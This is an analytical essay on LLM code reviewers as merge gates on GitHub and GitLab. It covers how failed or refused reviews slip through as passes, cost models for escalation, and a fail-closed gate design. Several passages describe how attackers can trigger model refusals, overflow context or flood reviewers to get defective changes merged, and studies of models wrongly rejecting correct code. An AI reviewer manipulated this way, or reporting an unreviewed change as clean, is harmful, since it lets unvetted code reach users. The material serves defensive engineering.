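Suppose the team with the sixty-line login change runs its own LLM code reviewer on GitHub Actions, where a workflow is a file that describes a group of jobs. This team's workflow has two jobs. The review job calls the model and saves the findings, and the gate job reads them and fails if any are critical.

```yaml
jobs:
  review:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
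    steps:
      - run: ./run-llm-review.sh

  gate:
    needs: review
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - run: ./check-findings.sh
```

The team makes only the gate job a required check. This seems reasonable, because the gate job is the one that decides.

If the model provider is down, the review script exits with an error and the review job fails. The gate job depends on the review job, so GitHub skips it. The branch rule requires a successful gate job on the latest commit, but GitHub counts a skipped job as successful. The login change can then merge, although no model has reviewed it.

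The pull request page still shows a red cross beside the review job, which will probably stop an engineer who looks at the list of checks, but it won't stop software that merges changes automatically. In September 2026, for example, CodeRabbit (2026) added rules that can merge a low-risk pull request once its required checks and reviews pass.

GitHub says only that the skipped job "may not block merging", because the outcome depends on what else the team requires. If the review job were also a required check, its failure would block the merge.

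This mistake is hard to find by testing because it shows up only when the review job itself breaks. If the team plants a critical bug to test the gate, the model reports the bug, and the gate job runs and stops the merge as intended.

GitHub's documented correction is to combine "needs" with a condition called always(), which starts the gate job even if the review job has failed:

```yaml
  gate:
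    needs: review
    if: always()
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - run: test "${{ needs.review.result }}" = "success"
      - run: ./check-findings.sh
```

The condition guarantees only that the gate job starts. The added test line then fails the gate job unless the review job succeeded. Without that line, the gate job would try to read the saved findings immediately, and if the crash had left no file, the result would depend on how the script handles that.

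The test also depends on the review job's own error handling. The freeCodeCamp reviewer's job ends normally even when it can't read the model's output, so it would pass the test. The test fails if the review job is skipped, so a team that doesn't review some pull requests, such as those from a trusted bot, has to allow for them explicitly.

CircleCI, another service that runs automated jobs, had planned to report skipped jobs to GitHub as successes. It dropped that plan and decided to report nothing for them, as it explains in *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration*. If a required check never arrives, GitHub blocks the merge, so nobody can bypass the check by getting the job skipped. CircleCI expected to finish the change by the end of June 2025.

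### Why a skipped workflow blocks instead

When a condition skips a job inside a running workflow, GitHub reports that job as a success. But if GitHub skips the whole workflow because of a path filter, branch filter or commit message, the workflow's checks stay pending and block the merge.

In GitHub's example, a required build runs only when a pull request changes files in a scripts folder. A pull request that changes only a file in the main folder never starts the build, so GitHub keeps waiting for its result.

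Each LLM review costs money, so a team will probably want to skip reviews of documentation changes. If the review is a required check and the team adds a path filter to its workflow, every pull request that changes only documentation gets stuck. Moving the filter into a condition on the job lets those pull requests merge, but it also lets through anything else that the condition leaves out by mistake. For example, if someone moves the login module to a folder that the condition doesn't list, changes to it will pass the required check without a review. GitHub advises against requiring workflows that it might skip.

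The blocking rule does have one advantage. An author can skip a workflow with an instruction in the commit message, but if the reviewer's workflow is required, skipping it only blocks the author's own pull request.

A merge queue can cause the same kind of deadlock. The queue takes approved pull requests in turn and runs the required checks again on the combined code before merging. GitHub announces each of these runs with a separate event, and a workflow that doesn't listen for the event never reports a result, so the merge fails. The Cursor forum post *Allow Bugbot to pass GitHub merge queue* describes a team that made Bugbot, Cursor's code reviewer, a required check. Every run in the team's merge queue then got stuck waiting for it. These failures are disruptive, but people report them quickly.

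### What the review products report

Most teams buy a reviewer instead of writing one, so the vendor decides what the tool reports when a review breaks. The table draws on documentation from Anthropic, Qodex, CodeRabbit and GitHub, and on Cursor's *Bugbot*, Sentry's *Code Review* and GitLab's *Code Review Flow*. Sentry is an error-monitoring company, and GitLab Duo is GitLab's AI assistant.

| Product | What an error or timeout leaves | Effect on the merge |
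|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Review | A neutral check with the error in its title | None |
| Cursor Bugbot | A neutral check after an internal error | None |
| CodeRabbit | A neutral check, or a successful commit status | None, unless the team turns on a setting |
| Qodex | A neutral check after a model or GitHub error, a failed one if the review couldn't finish | A failed check blocks if the team requires it |
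| Sentry | A red error or a neutral check, depending on which part of the documentation is right | Unclear |
| GitHub Copilot | An error message and no review | None by default, but the merge waits if it needs Copilot's approval |
| GitLab Duo | An error message | None on a first review, but an earlier request for changes stays in force |

Vendors give similar reasons for letting changes through. Qodex says it "never gates a merge because its own infrastructure had a problem". Sentry gives a neutral result so that developers don't blame their own code for a fault in its service. CodeRabbit lets the check pass when a developer has used up their reviews, so that the limit never blocks a merge.

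Vendors have fair reasons to fail open, letting a merge proceed when the reviewer gives no verdict. A developer can't repair a vendor's servers, and an outage would otherwise stop work at every customer at once. Failing open also reduces complaints to the vendor. Whether it is wise depends on the change, which the vendor knows little about.

Anthropic's reviewer is the most consistent because its check always ends neutral. Requiring that check therefore only delays the merge until the review ends.

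#### Bugbot's neutral result has several meanings

Bugbot's check is neutral if Bugbot found bugs, if a newer commit cancelled the run, or if Bugbot had an internal error. A neutral check satisfies the merge requirement. This does little harm when a run is cancelled, because the newer commit needs its own check. But a commit also meets the requirement if Bugbot found a serious bug in it, or broke before finding anything.

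Cursor recommends making the Bugbot check required so that Bugbot runs before a merge. This ensures only that Bugbot starts a run, because a run that ends in an internal error also satisfies the requirement. Some organisations can set the check to fail on unresolved findings, but Cursor lists no setting that makes the check fail after an error.

A team could write its own rule that accepts only "success". The forum thread *Why does Cursor Bugbot keep a PR check neutral* comes from a team that required this. Bugbot's latest run had found nothing new, but the check stayed neutral, and the poster suspected unresolved findings from earlier runs. That explanation fits Cursor's documentation, which reserves "success" for a pull request with no new issues and no unresolved Bugbot comments. A reply instead said that a neutral check means Bugbot hasn't run on the latest push. Users who can't agree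 on what a neutral check means are unlikely to notice when it hides an error.

Enterprise customers can get a clearer answer from Cursor's programming interface, which lists each completed review together with the commit it covered.

#### CodeRabbit's check can pass without a review

CodeRabbit has a setting, off by default, that marks a review as failed if it stops on an error, so that a required check blocks the merge. With the setting off, GitHub shows such a review as a neutral check. GitLab, Bitbucket and Azure DevOps, where CodeRabbit uses a commit status, show it as a success with the error in the description.

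The setting doesn't cover usage limits. CodeRabbit allows a developer on its Essentials plan five reviews an hour, which someone pushing small fixes one at a time can use up. Later pushes get a comment explaining that no review ran and a check that doesn't block the merge. CodeRabbit calls the comment the authoritative signal, but a merge gate doesn't read comments. Since 27 October 2026, GitHub has shown these checks as skipped or neutral, which is more accurate than a plain pass but has the same effect on the merge.

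By default, CodeRabbit also pauses automatic reviews of a pull request after five reviewed commits. Its announcement of the new check shows GitHub listing a paused review as skipped, and a skipped status satisfies a required check. Unless someone asks for another review, the most heavily reworked pull requests are therefore the most likely to merge with their last commits unreviewed.

CodeRabbit can also approve pull requests, and its rules for doing so are stricter. It approves automatically only if it has reviewed the latest commit, and it withholds approval if a risk assessment that the team requires is missing or has failed. But if it has already approved a pull request and the next push hits the usage limit, the old approval stays. The new code can then merge using the approval given to the old code, unless the repository's rules cancel approvals after each push. Copilot avoids this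 problem because its approval lapses when new commits arrive.

Since September 2026, CodeRabbit's command-line tool has exited with code 1 if a review fails or is incomplete. Since October, teams can also make it exit with code 2 for findings above a chosen severity. GitHub Actions normally fails a job on any nonzero exit code, so a team that runs the tool in its own required job will block the merge after a failed or incomplete review. CodeRabbit's hosted check allows the merge by default in the same situation.

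#### Qodex and Sentry contradict themselves

Qodex reports errors from the model or from GitHub as neutral. If a review runs out of budget, reaches its step limit or fails while finishing, Qodex fails the check and posts no findings, so that the author knows the review didn't finish. The next push starts another review.

The distinction is sensible, but an outsider would struggle to predict which category a given fault will fall into. The documentation also contradicts itself. Qodex writes that the check is always neutral unless a team turns on blocking, and that only verified findings can make it fail. Both statements conflict with the rule for unfinished reviews, so a team should test that rule before relying on it.

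A Qodex review can also end without a result. Qodex explains that if the model call times out while GitHub is having problems, the message reporting the failure may also be lost, leaving the check "in progress". A restart of Qodex's server can also leave the check in this state. If the check is required, it blocks the merge until a new review replaces it. The same model timeout can therefore let a change through when GitHub is working normally and block it when GitHub is not.

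An author can avoid a Qodex review by turning off automatic reviews, either in the pull request's description or in the settings, which Qodex reads from the pull request's own branch. Any resulting check is neutral, so it satisfies the requirement. The option is intended for machine-generated changes that need no review, but it isn't limited to them.

Sentry's documentation is inconsistent about what happens after a service problem or a timeout. The check returns a red error according to the list of check results, but a neutral result according to the answers to common questions. Sentry also advises teams not to require the check, because a service disruption could then block merges, which suggests that the red error is correct. The inconsistency won't matter for long, because Sentry is removing the reviewer on 8 December 2026.

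#### Copilot and GitLab Duo use reviews instead of checks

GitHub doesn't count Copilot's default comments toward a pull request's required approvals, so if Copilot fails, the pull request doesn't lose any of them.

On 15 December 2025, 46.97% of requests for a Copilot code review failed over about three hours, according to GitHub's *Copilot Code Review is degraded, and not returning responses to users* (2025). An internal service that depends on a model had slowed down, and requests began to time out. Users saw a message that Copilot had been unable to review the pull request, and had to request the review again. GitHub posted its first public notice almost two and a half hours after the trouble began.

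Copilot couldn't approve pull requests then, so the outage didn't block merges that needed only human approvals and other checks. Now that GitHub lets Copilot's approval count, a similar outage could hold up pull requests in any repository that relies on that approval. Someone would have to request the review again or ask a colleague to approve.

GitLab has been more cautious. In a beta feature, Duo approves a merge request if it finds nothing to comment on and requests changes if it does. Its approval never counts toward the required number, but its request for changes can block the merge in projects where a human reviewer's request can. If Duo's first review fails, the failure doesn't block the merge. If Duo has already requested changes and the follow-up review fails, the merge stays blocked until Duo approves or a person overrides the request, even if somebody has already fixed the code.

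GitLab's *Troubleshooting Code Review Flow* lists a separate error code for each common failure, including running out of credits and failing to start the job. One code means that Duo finished the review but couldn't post its comments despite several attempts. If Duo found a serious bug, the author won't learn of it unless someone requests a new review.

Duo can also approve after a partial review. GitLab collects up to about 1 MiB of data for a review and cuts anything larger down to about 800 KiB. Duo's more thorough Standard review includes a notice if it didn't cover the whole diff. GitLab describes no such notice for the Lite review, which is the default. In an older version of the reviewer, if the first request for a large change fails, GitLab retries without the original files. If that fails too, the author gets a generic error message.

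### A missing count that a script reads as zero

A gate script for Claude Code Review reads the severity counts from the last line of the check's details, and Anthropic publishes a command that extracts them. The counts might show two important findings, one minor finding and no pre-existing ones. The script should block the merge if there are any important findings.

Anthropic's command is fairly safe on its own. If the line is missing, the command tries to split text that isn't there and ends with an error, which would normally fail the job. The trap opens when someone builds on it. A typical script might look like this, with Anthropic's command shortened to its first two words:

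```bash
important=$(gh api ... | jq .normal)
if [ "$important" -gt 0 ]; then exit 1; fi
```

If the severity line is missing, the command that pipes into jq fails, but the shell that GitHub Actions uses by default checks only whether the last command, jq, succeeded. With no input, jq prints nothing and succeeds. The script then compares an empty value with zero, which is invalid and logs an error. Because the comparison is inside an "if", the shell treats it as false and continues. The job succeeds, and the gate passes the unreviewed change.

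A developer who notices the error message may make things worse by adding a default of zero for missing values. The script then runs without an error, and the log no longer contains any sign that a value was missing.

The key names can cause a similar mistake. Anthropic stores the number of important findings under "normal", so a script that looks for "important" and defaults to zero when the key is missing will approve every change, including those in which Claude reported serious bugs.

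A count can be missing for ordinary reasons too. Claude's reviews take 20 minutes on average, so a script that starts when the author pushes will usually run before the counts exist. If the team has Claude review each pull request only once, later commits may have no Claude check for the script to read.

Anthropic's documentation doesn't specify whether the check's details still contain the severity line after an internal error or a timeout. If the line is missing, a script that requires a count will block the merge. If the line is present but all its counts are zero, the same script will allow the merge, because a clean review has the same counts.

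A script can guard against both cases by also checking the title, since Anthropic gives the wording for errors and timeouts. Anthropic doesn't give the exact wording for a completed review, so the script can reject those two titles but can't require the correct one. To find out what the line contains after a failure, a team would have to inspect the details of a failed review.

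## Is it better to block the change, call a person or let it through?

A merge gate that can recognise a failed review still needs a rule for whether to block the change, send it to a person (escalation) or let it merge. Rerunning the review is usually much cheaper than a person's time, so a team should normally try that first. But some changes, such as those that trigger a guardrail, may fail every time.

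### Chow's reject option

Pattern recognition has a similar problem. A machine that reads postcodes, for example, can guess at an unclear digit or pass the envelope to a clerk. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gives the best rule for when such a system should decline to answer.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states Chow's rule for a yes-or-no question. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for passing the case on. The system answers "yes" if the probability of yes is above 1 − c, answers "no" if it is below c, and otherwise passes the case on. If c is 0.2, the system answers only when it is more than 80% sure.

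Applied to code review, Chow's rule chooses between blocking the change, merging it and calling a person. It needs some changes to fit, because missing a defect usually does far more harm than blocking a sound change, and the person may miss the defect too. Some later rules in the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) account for the harm each kind of error does. Chow's rule also needs a probability for each case, which a failed review doesn't supply. The team knows only that the review failed, but this is useful evidence if reviews fail more often on defective changes than on clean ones.

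### A worked example

Let q be the share of changes that contain a serious defect. Let a be the chance that the reviewer gives no verdict on a defective change, and b the chance that it gives none on a clean change. If a change ends without a verdict, then:

```
chance of a defect = qa / (qa + (1 − q)b)
```

Calling a person pays when this chance, times the person's detection rate, times the loss avoided, exceeds the cost of the review.

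Suppose q is 0.1%, b is 2%, a person finds 60% of serious defects, a defect that reaches the project costs $50,000, and a person's review costs $100. These numbers are illustrative, but two have some support. The 2% is close to the rate of unreadable verdicts that Shen and colleagues got, and the 60% is close to the 59% of reviewers who found a planted vulnerability in an experiment described in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021).

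If a is also 2%, failures are unrelated to defects, and the chance of a defect stays at 0.1%. Calling a person then saves $30 on average (0.1% × 60% × $50,000), which is less than the $100 it costs.

Suppose attackers plant text that raises a to 50%. The chance of a defect then rises to about 2.4% and the expected saving to about $730, so calling a person is clearly worthwhile.

The same numbers give an expected cost for each option:

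| What the gate does | Cost if a is 2% | Cost if a is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Lets the change merge | $50 | About $1,220 |
| Calls a person | $120 | About $590 |
| Blocks the change for good | The value of the change, if it was sound | The value of the change, if it was sound |

The cost of calling a person includes the defects that the person misses. When a is 50%, blocking is the cheapest option for a change worth less than about $600. A stranger's small spelling fix might be worth that little, but a feature that took a week to write would not be. Most gates block a change only until somebody acts, so in practice blocking often means calling a person later.

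With these numbers, calling a person is worthwhile once the chance of a defect exceeds 0.33%, which happens when a is more than about 3.3 times b. That chance depends on the ratio of a to b, not on their size. If a reviewer fails on a fifth of good changes and a fifth of bad ones, many more changes go unreviewed, but a failure is still no evidence of whether a change is defective.

The answer also depends on how much a defect could cost and who wrote the change. If the loss would be above about $167,000, calling a person pays even when the failure is pure chance. A defect in a login module may well cost that much, while one in an internal dashboard probably wouldn't. If 1% of a new contributor's changes have serious defects, having a person review one after a chance failure saves $300 on average.

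### Let the cause guide the response

A team can estimate b from its logs, because nearly all changes are clean and the overall rate of missing verdicts will be close to b. Estimating a is much harder. At 1,000 changes a month and a q of 0.1%, the team gets about one seriously defective change a month, and may not discover the defect for a long time. The team could run the reviewer on old changes now known to be defective, but those wouldn't include future attacks.

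Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, show that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. They propose replacing the single threshold with several that are related to the classes in the data. A team can borrow this idea by handling each cause of failure separately, since the cause roughly indicates the ratio between a and b.

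An outage or a spending cap affects every change that arrives while it lasts, so a and b should be about equal. The team can wait and retry, or let low-risk changes through. An answer that hits the output limit is a little more suspicious, because a change with many problems produces a longer list of findings. A change that overflows the context window deserves even more attention, because a large change has more room for mistakes and attackers have padded files on purpose.

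A refusal is stronger evidence of a defect in some projects than in others. A team that writes security tools will routinely get refusals on sound changes, so a refusal there is weak evidence. A billing system has no reason to contain text about weapons, so a refusal there is more suspicious. If the reviewer refuses 5% of the billing system's defective changes but only 0.1% of its clean ones, a refused change has about a 4.8% chance of being defective, and calling a person saves more than $1,400 on average.

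A single rule for every missing verdict will send harmless changes to human reviewers after an outage, or let a change through despite a suspicious refusal, or both.

### The case for failing open

A gate that holds a change until a person reads it can cause a long delay. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests written by AI agents on GitHub. The median time from opening a pull request to a review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier part of each person's record to 13.5 hours in the later part. If the held change fixes a security hole, users stay exposed while it waits. But when b is 2%, only about one change in 50 has to wait, and an override like Cloudflare's lets engineers merge an urgent fix.

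Developers also lose trust in a gate that blocks their changes for reasons unrelated to their code. They may start asking for overrides by habit, even when the reviewer has found a real problem. Explaining the cause clearly would probably help, because developers can accept an outage more easily than an unexplained failure. Letting changes through when the reviewer fails can damage trust too, if developers learn that a serious defect was merged without the check having run.

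Outages are the most convincing reason to fail open. If the model provider goes down, a gate that fails closed can stop all merges across a company, which is partly why so many vendors let changes through by default. The formula supports that default for ordinary changes, because an outage isn't evidence about whether a particular change is safe.

But this relies on people submitting the same changes during an outage as at any other time. Providers usually announce outages publicly, and an attacker with a stolen account can wait for one. For login code, payments and build scripts, holding changes for a few hours is probably better than taking that risk.

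### The case for failing closed

When a gate fails open, an attacker can get a bad change merged by causing a refusal or any other failure. A gate that requires a verdict before merging prevents this.

How much failing closed protects a team depends on who can open a pull request. In a private repository where only employees can, most defects are honest mistakes, which are unlikely to trigger a guardrail. A public project has more reason to fail closed because it accepts changes from strangers, but strangers can also trigger blocks deliberately to cause delays.

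Failing closed also makes faults visible, as Saltzer and Schroeder argued, because developers complain when they can't merge. But a team with a deadline may respond by making the check optional, intending to fix it later, and then the gate always fails open.

Whether failing closed saves money depends on the chance of a defect as well as its cost. People often argue for it by comparing only the losses, such as $100 for a review against $50,000 for a defect. But the team pays for every review, and at a 0.1% chance of a defect it would spend $100 to save $30 on average. The comparison supports failing closed only where the chance of a defect or the possible loss is well above those in this example.

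### How attackers can exploit escalation

Holding changes for human review gives attackers a new target, the reviewers. ESET warns that attackers could steer AI agents towards actions that require human review and exploit the resulting delays, but it names no real attack of this kind.

An attacker could easily flood the team by using a script to open 200 harmless pull requests that all make the LLM reviewer refuse. Reading them at $100 each would cost the team $20,000, and the readers would be tired and behind schedule when the harmful change arrived.

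A flood of harmless decoys also distorts the formula. If the decoys raise b from 2% to 20% while a stays at 50%, the chance of a defect falls to about 0.25% and the expected saving falls to $75. A team that followed the formula mechanically would then stop calling people, even though one of the held changes was dangerous.

The team can avoid this by doing the calculation separately for decoys and ordinary changes. An unsolicited change from an unknown account, with text that triggers a guardrail, is usually worth very little to the project. The gate can block it without calling anyone, leaving people free to review changes the project needs. This won't work against an attacker who has taken over a trusted developer's account, because blocking that developer's changes would also stop real work.

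An attacker might instead want to delay a particular change, such as the fix for a vulnerability they are exploiting. On many public projects anyone can comment on a pull request, and some LLM reviewers include earlier comments in the prompt. If the gate fails closed, a stranger's comment might hold up the fix.

### Wrong rejections and false alarms

The people who handle missing verdicts usually also deal with developers who say that the reviewer rejected sound code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) measured how often models reject correct code. Five models judged, without running tests, whether code met the requirements of more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct solution and a buggy one.

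Even with the simplest prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 26%, 40% and 59% of the correct solutions in three sets of tasks. The models often reported a logic error that didn't exist or added a requirement that wasn't in the task.

A stricter prompt made some models worse. When Jin and Chen also asked GPT-4o to explain its answer and propose a fix, its rate of wrong rejections in the first set rose from 26% to 73%, while its rate of false approvals fell from 2.4% to zero. That trade-off looks poor when defects are rare. If only one of 1,000 changes had a serious defect, the stricter prompt would cause about 470 more wrong rejections. Sorting them out at $100 each would cost about $47,000, while the prompt would prevent about $1,200 in expected losses from the defect.

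Jin and Chen reduced wrong rejections by running both the original code and the model's proposed fix, and overturning the rejection if the fix was unnecessary or harmful. Across the five models, this cut the average rate of wrong rejections in the first set from 55% to 16%, though false approvals rose slightly for most models. The method depends on good tests, which many projects lack for the code that most needs them.

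Newer models do better, at least when they can run code. In the test by Shen and colleagues, Opus 5.5 wrongly rejected 2 of 35 correct patches at every effort setting, and Haiku 5.5 wrongly rejected 2 to 7, depending on the setting. The sample is small, but 2 in 35 is about 6%, roughly three times the 2% rate of missing verdicts in the worked example. Wrong rejections may therefore take more of a team's reviewing time than missing verdicts do.

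Datadog, which sells monitoring software, instead uses an LLM to scan changes after they merge, looking only for malicious code. Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues describe the scanner in *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*. When the scanner finds something suspicious, it alerts or pages a security engineer. A scanner failure can't hold up a merge, because the merge has already happened.

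Calling a person works only if false alarms are rare. Datadog handles nearly 10,000 pull requests a week. Its early prototypes wrongly flagged more than 10% of harmless changes, which at that volume would mean about 1,000 false alarms a week. After six months of work, Datadog cut the rate to 0.03%, or about three a week, which a security team can easily investigate.

The 0.03% false-alarm rate needs some caution because it can't come from the test set that Lamb and colleagues describe. That set has hundreds of pull requests, and a single false alarm among even 1,000 harmless changes would be 0.1%. The figure must come from a larger set, perhaps Datadog's everyday traffic. They also report a balanced accuracy above 93.5%, the average of the scanner's accuracy on malicious changes and its accuracy on harmless ones. With almost no false alarms, this implies that the scanner caught at least 87%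 of the malicious changes in the test set.

Checking a change after it is merged limits the damage from a flaw that attackers would need weeks to find and use. It helps less against code that steals passwords as soon as a build server runs it, because the theft may be over before an engineer opens the alert.

### How well people review

The worked example assumes that a person finds 60% of serious defects. That is probably too high for subtle defects, because the experiment behind that figure used a well-known kind of vulnerability.

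Reviewers find more vulnerabilities when they are told to look for them. In the 2021 experiment, 46% of the reviewers who had missed one type of vulnerability found it after the researchers told them there was one. In *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), 150 people were given a change with two planted vulnerabilities. Those told to focus on security were eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability as those who received no such instruction. Adding a security checklist brought no significant further gain, even when it was tailored to the change.

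The factor of eight presumably compares odds, not percentages. An eightfold rise in odds would take a detection rate from 30% to about 77%. That is still a large gain from one sentence of instruction, so an escalation message should include the reason the automated review failed. "The model refused to analyse this file" gives a human reviewer a reason to look for an attack, which "review required" does not.

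People seem to be worse at judging complicated changes, which are often the ones that an LLM code reviewer can't finish reviewing. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision. They accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Labeling the code as written by a person or by an AI made no clear difference.

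Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners what they would do if some doubt remained at the end of a review. About 44% said they would block an AI-written change, but only 19% would block a human-written one. These are questionnaire answers, and people may behave differently when they have many reviews waiting.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) describes an eye-tracking experiment in which some human-written code was labelled as AI-generated. The 32 participants looked at the labelled code for longer, up to 60% longer when it was more complex, but their eye movements gave no sign that they inspected it more thoroughly. The researchers didn't measure whether anyone found more bugs, so the extra time may have achieved nothing.

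Reviewers may also pay less attention as they do more reviews. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the reviewers approved 30.1% of AI-written pull requests in the earlier part of their records and 36.8% in the later part. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, comments on specific lines dropped by 22%. Over the same months, approvals of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell.

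Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload is the best explanation, but they acknowledge that the agents' code may simply have improved in 2025. The fall in comments doesn't show which explanation is right, because a reviewer who approves a change has less to comment on than one who asks for corrections. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that studies of AIDev, the collection of pull requests that Yu and colleagues used, reach opposite conclusions about acceptance and review effort, depending on which agents and projects they include.

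*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found a similar decline in leading open-source AI projects. As the projects produced more code, people wrote fewer review comments per line, and far fewer on code from heavily automated accounts. Comments per line is a rough measure, because AI-written code tends to be wordy and a longer change doesn't always need more discussion.

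If tired or hurried reviewers find only 30% of defects instead of 60%, the expected saving in the attack example falls from about $730 to about $370. Calling a person still saves money in that example, but the break-even chance of a defect rises to 0.67%. Every unnecessary escalation adds to reviewers' workload, which may lead them to find fewer defects in the changes that do need their attention.

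### When a person reads every change anyway

If a person reviews every change, the team has already paid the $100. If the model then gives no verdict, the team loses only what the model would have added. The gate can usually let the human reviewer decide, as long as they know the model gave no verdict, and telling them takes almost no effort.

If the model can approve changes alone, a missing verdict means nobody has read the code, and the full formula applies. After an outage, rerunning the review later is often better than calling a person. A model that catches half of serious defects would save about $25 on an average change, and the review may cost a few cents. Waiting is worthwhile if the delay costs the team less than that saving. If the model keeps refusing to review a sensitive change, a person needs to read it, because nothing else in the pipeline will.

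A team may be wrong about whether a person reviews the changes in its pipeline. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 AI-written pull requests on GitHub. No review appeared on 61% of them, and AI tools alone reviewed 59% of the rest, so about 84% had no human reviewer. In projects with both AI-written and human-written pull requests, about 70% of the AI-written ones and 69% of the human-written ones had no human reviewer.

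Some of these pull requests may never have merged, and a maintainer can read a change without posting a review. But a posted comment doesn't prove that a person checked the code. About 28% of the human comments on AI-written pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failed test. Before a team relies on human reviewers when the model fails, it should check how many recently merged changes a person reviewed.

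## Which designs keep a failed review from counting as a pass?

A merge gate can distinguish a failed review from a clean one only if the reviewer records the failure, and many reviewers don't. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (Evron, 2026) examined 12 open-source programs that use a model to look for vulnerabilities. Three treated a reply they couldn't parse as "no vulnerability". In a separate test, six programs dropped the same vulnerable code before a model could read it, and five of them didn't mention this in their reports.

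Evron proposes that a program should never report a failure as a pass, and should keep "not analyzed" separate from "clean". The freeCodeCamp reviewer follows only the first rule. When it gets an unreadable reply, it returns "fail" with a high-severity finding about the format error. A developer who reads the finding will understand what happened, but a script that counts high-severity findings will record a defect in the code.

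### A gate that passes only complete reviews

The gate below passes a change only if the review completed, covered every changed file and found nothing serious. It records any other outcome with its cause.

```text
files  = changed_files(commit)           # from Git, deletions included
result = INCOMPLETE                      # the default

for f in files:
    if filter_skips(f):
        cause[f] = none if other_tool_checked(f) else "skipped"
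    else:
        answer    = ask_model(f)
        cause[f]  = why_unusable(answer) # refused, timed out, cut short,

# unreadable, partly read, or none
        findings += readable_findings(answer)

findings += static_analysis(commit)      # runs whatever the model did

if any finding is serious:
    result = BLOCK
else if files is not empty
        and static analysis finished
        and every file has cause "none":
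    result = PASS

save(commit, reviewer_version, result, cause, findings)
report "success" if result is PASS, otherwise "failure"
```

INCOMPLETE covers both a missing verdict and a partial review. It is also the default, so a program that crashes halfway never reports a success. On GitHub, the job that runs this code has to start even when earlier jobs fail, because GitHub counts a skipped job as a success.

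The list of files comes from Git because a reviewer can't report a file it never received. In Evron's study, a program from Anthropic fetched only the first 100 changed files, the most GitHub returns per request, and could lose the rest in a fallback mode. Another, from the web hosting company Vercel, left out deleted files, so it could miss a change that removes a security check. The gate also has to reject an empty list. Otherwise, if the request for the list failed and returned nothing, the gate would find no cause against any file and pass the change.

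The program should determine which files were covered from its own record of what it sent, since a model's output may list files as read that it never opened. That record still shows only that the text reached the model.

A strict coverage rule would stop almost every change that touches a lock file. The gate therefore accepts a skipped file if another tool, such as a dependency scanner, has checked it. Choosing a tool for each kind of skipped file is probably most of the work in adopting this design.

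Saving the commit and the reviewer's version with each result keeps the pipeline from using an old result in place of a new one. One of Evron's programs reused "clean" verdicts after its own logic had changed, and another skipped any repository that already had a results file.

#### A refused file, step by step

Suppose the login change also adds a copied third-party script, and a comment in the script triggers the provider's guardrail. The model reviews the login module and finds no problems. For the script, the API returns a refusal with no content. The program checks the stop reason before parsing the response and records the script as refused.

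Static analysis then runs on the whole change. If the analysis reports that the script decodes a long string and executes it, the gate blocks the change. If the analysis finds nothing, the result stays INCOMPLETE and the gate reports a failure, with the cause "refused" beside the script's name. Whether to retry, block or call a person depends on how suspicious a refusal is in that project.

The message on the pull request should name the file but not quote the comment, or the next review may refuse too.

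Researchers have tested parts of this design and some additions to it, including static analysis, code-only reviews, and removing comments and descriptions. Sandboxing, treating refusals as warnings, and splitting a review by file are mostly recommendations.

### Static analysis and sandboxes

Static analysis checks code against fixed rules without running it. It has no guardrail to trigger, so it still works when the model refuses. Cohen recommends keeping such checks running, and lists the signs that, without a model, exposed the malware in JFrog's test. These signs included install-time code in a package that supposedly held only type definitions, and an obfuscated string that the program executed.

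Static analysis also misses a lot. *Cross-Cutting Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Code via Metamorphic Testing* (2026) compared four analysers with its own testing method on 3,700 pieces of AI-written code. The four together flagged 34.2% of them, and the study's method flagged 68.8%. The analysers caught 44 of the 651 cases of passwords or keys written into the code, and none of the cases that bypassed an access check. Some of the gap may be false alarms from the study's method, but a static analysis that finds nothing is still weak evidence that a file the LLM refused to review is safe.

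Models and analysers seem to miss different things. Snyk, which sells an analyser, reports in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) that all 25 model runs on one project found a database vulnerability that its own product hadn't reported and that was probably real. In another case, all 25 runs reported a vulnerability that Snyk considers a likely false alarm, so agreement across runs doesn't prove that a finding is correct. Snyk used its analyser's findings as the answer key, so the benchmark can't measure how much the analyser misses.

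A team can also put the analyser's warnings into the model's prompt. This was the best of the four defences Thornton tested. It recovered 47% of the vulnerabilities that models had missed, but the test samples suited analysers.

The hints may affect how readily the model reports flaws. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026), changing the text around the code made eight models more or less willing to flag it, but no better at telling vulnerable code from sound code. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes a similar experiment whose added text included a note that an automated analysis had marked the function safe. A clean result from the analyser could therefore make the model less likely to report a flaw that only the model can find. Sending the analyser's findings straight to the gate, as the pseudocode does, avoids this.

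The gate shouldn't require the tools to agree, either. Evron helps maintain a program called raptor, which downgraded any finding that only the model had made, so it could drop a correct one. Evron recommends using agreement to rank findings, not to decide which ones to keep.

Whoever writes the code can sometimes silence the analyser too, because many analysers let a developer suppress a warning with a code comment. A program from Cisco left this feature on when it ran Semgrep, a widely used analyser, and the suppressed warnings were missing from its reports. A gate that checks strangers' code should use Semgrep's option to ignore such comments, although honest developers then lose a convenient way to dismiss false alarms.

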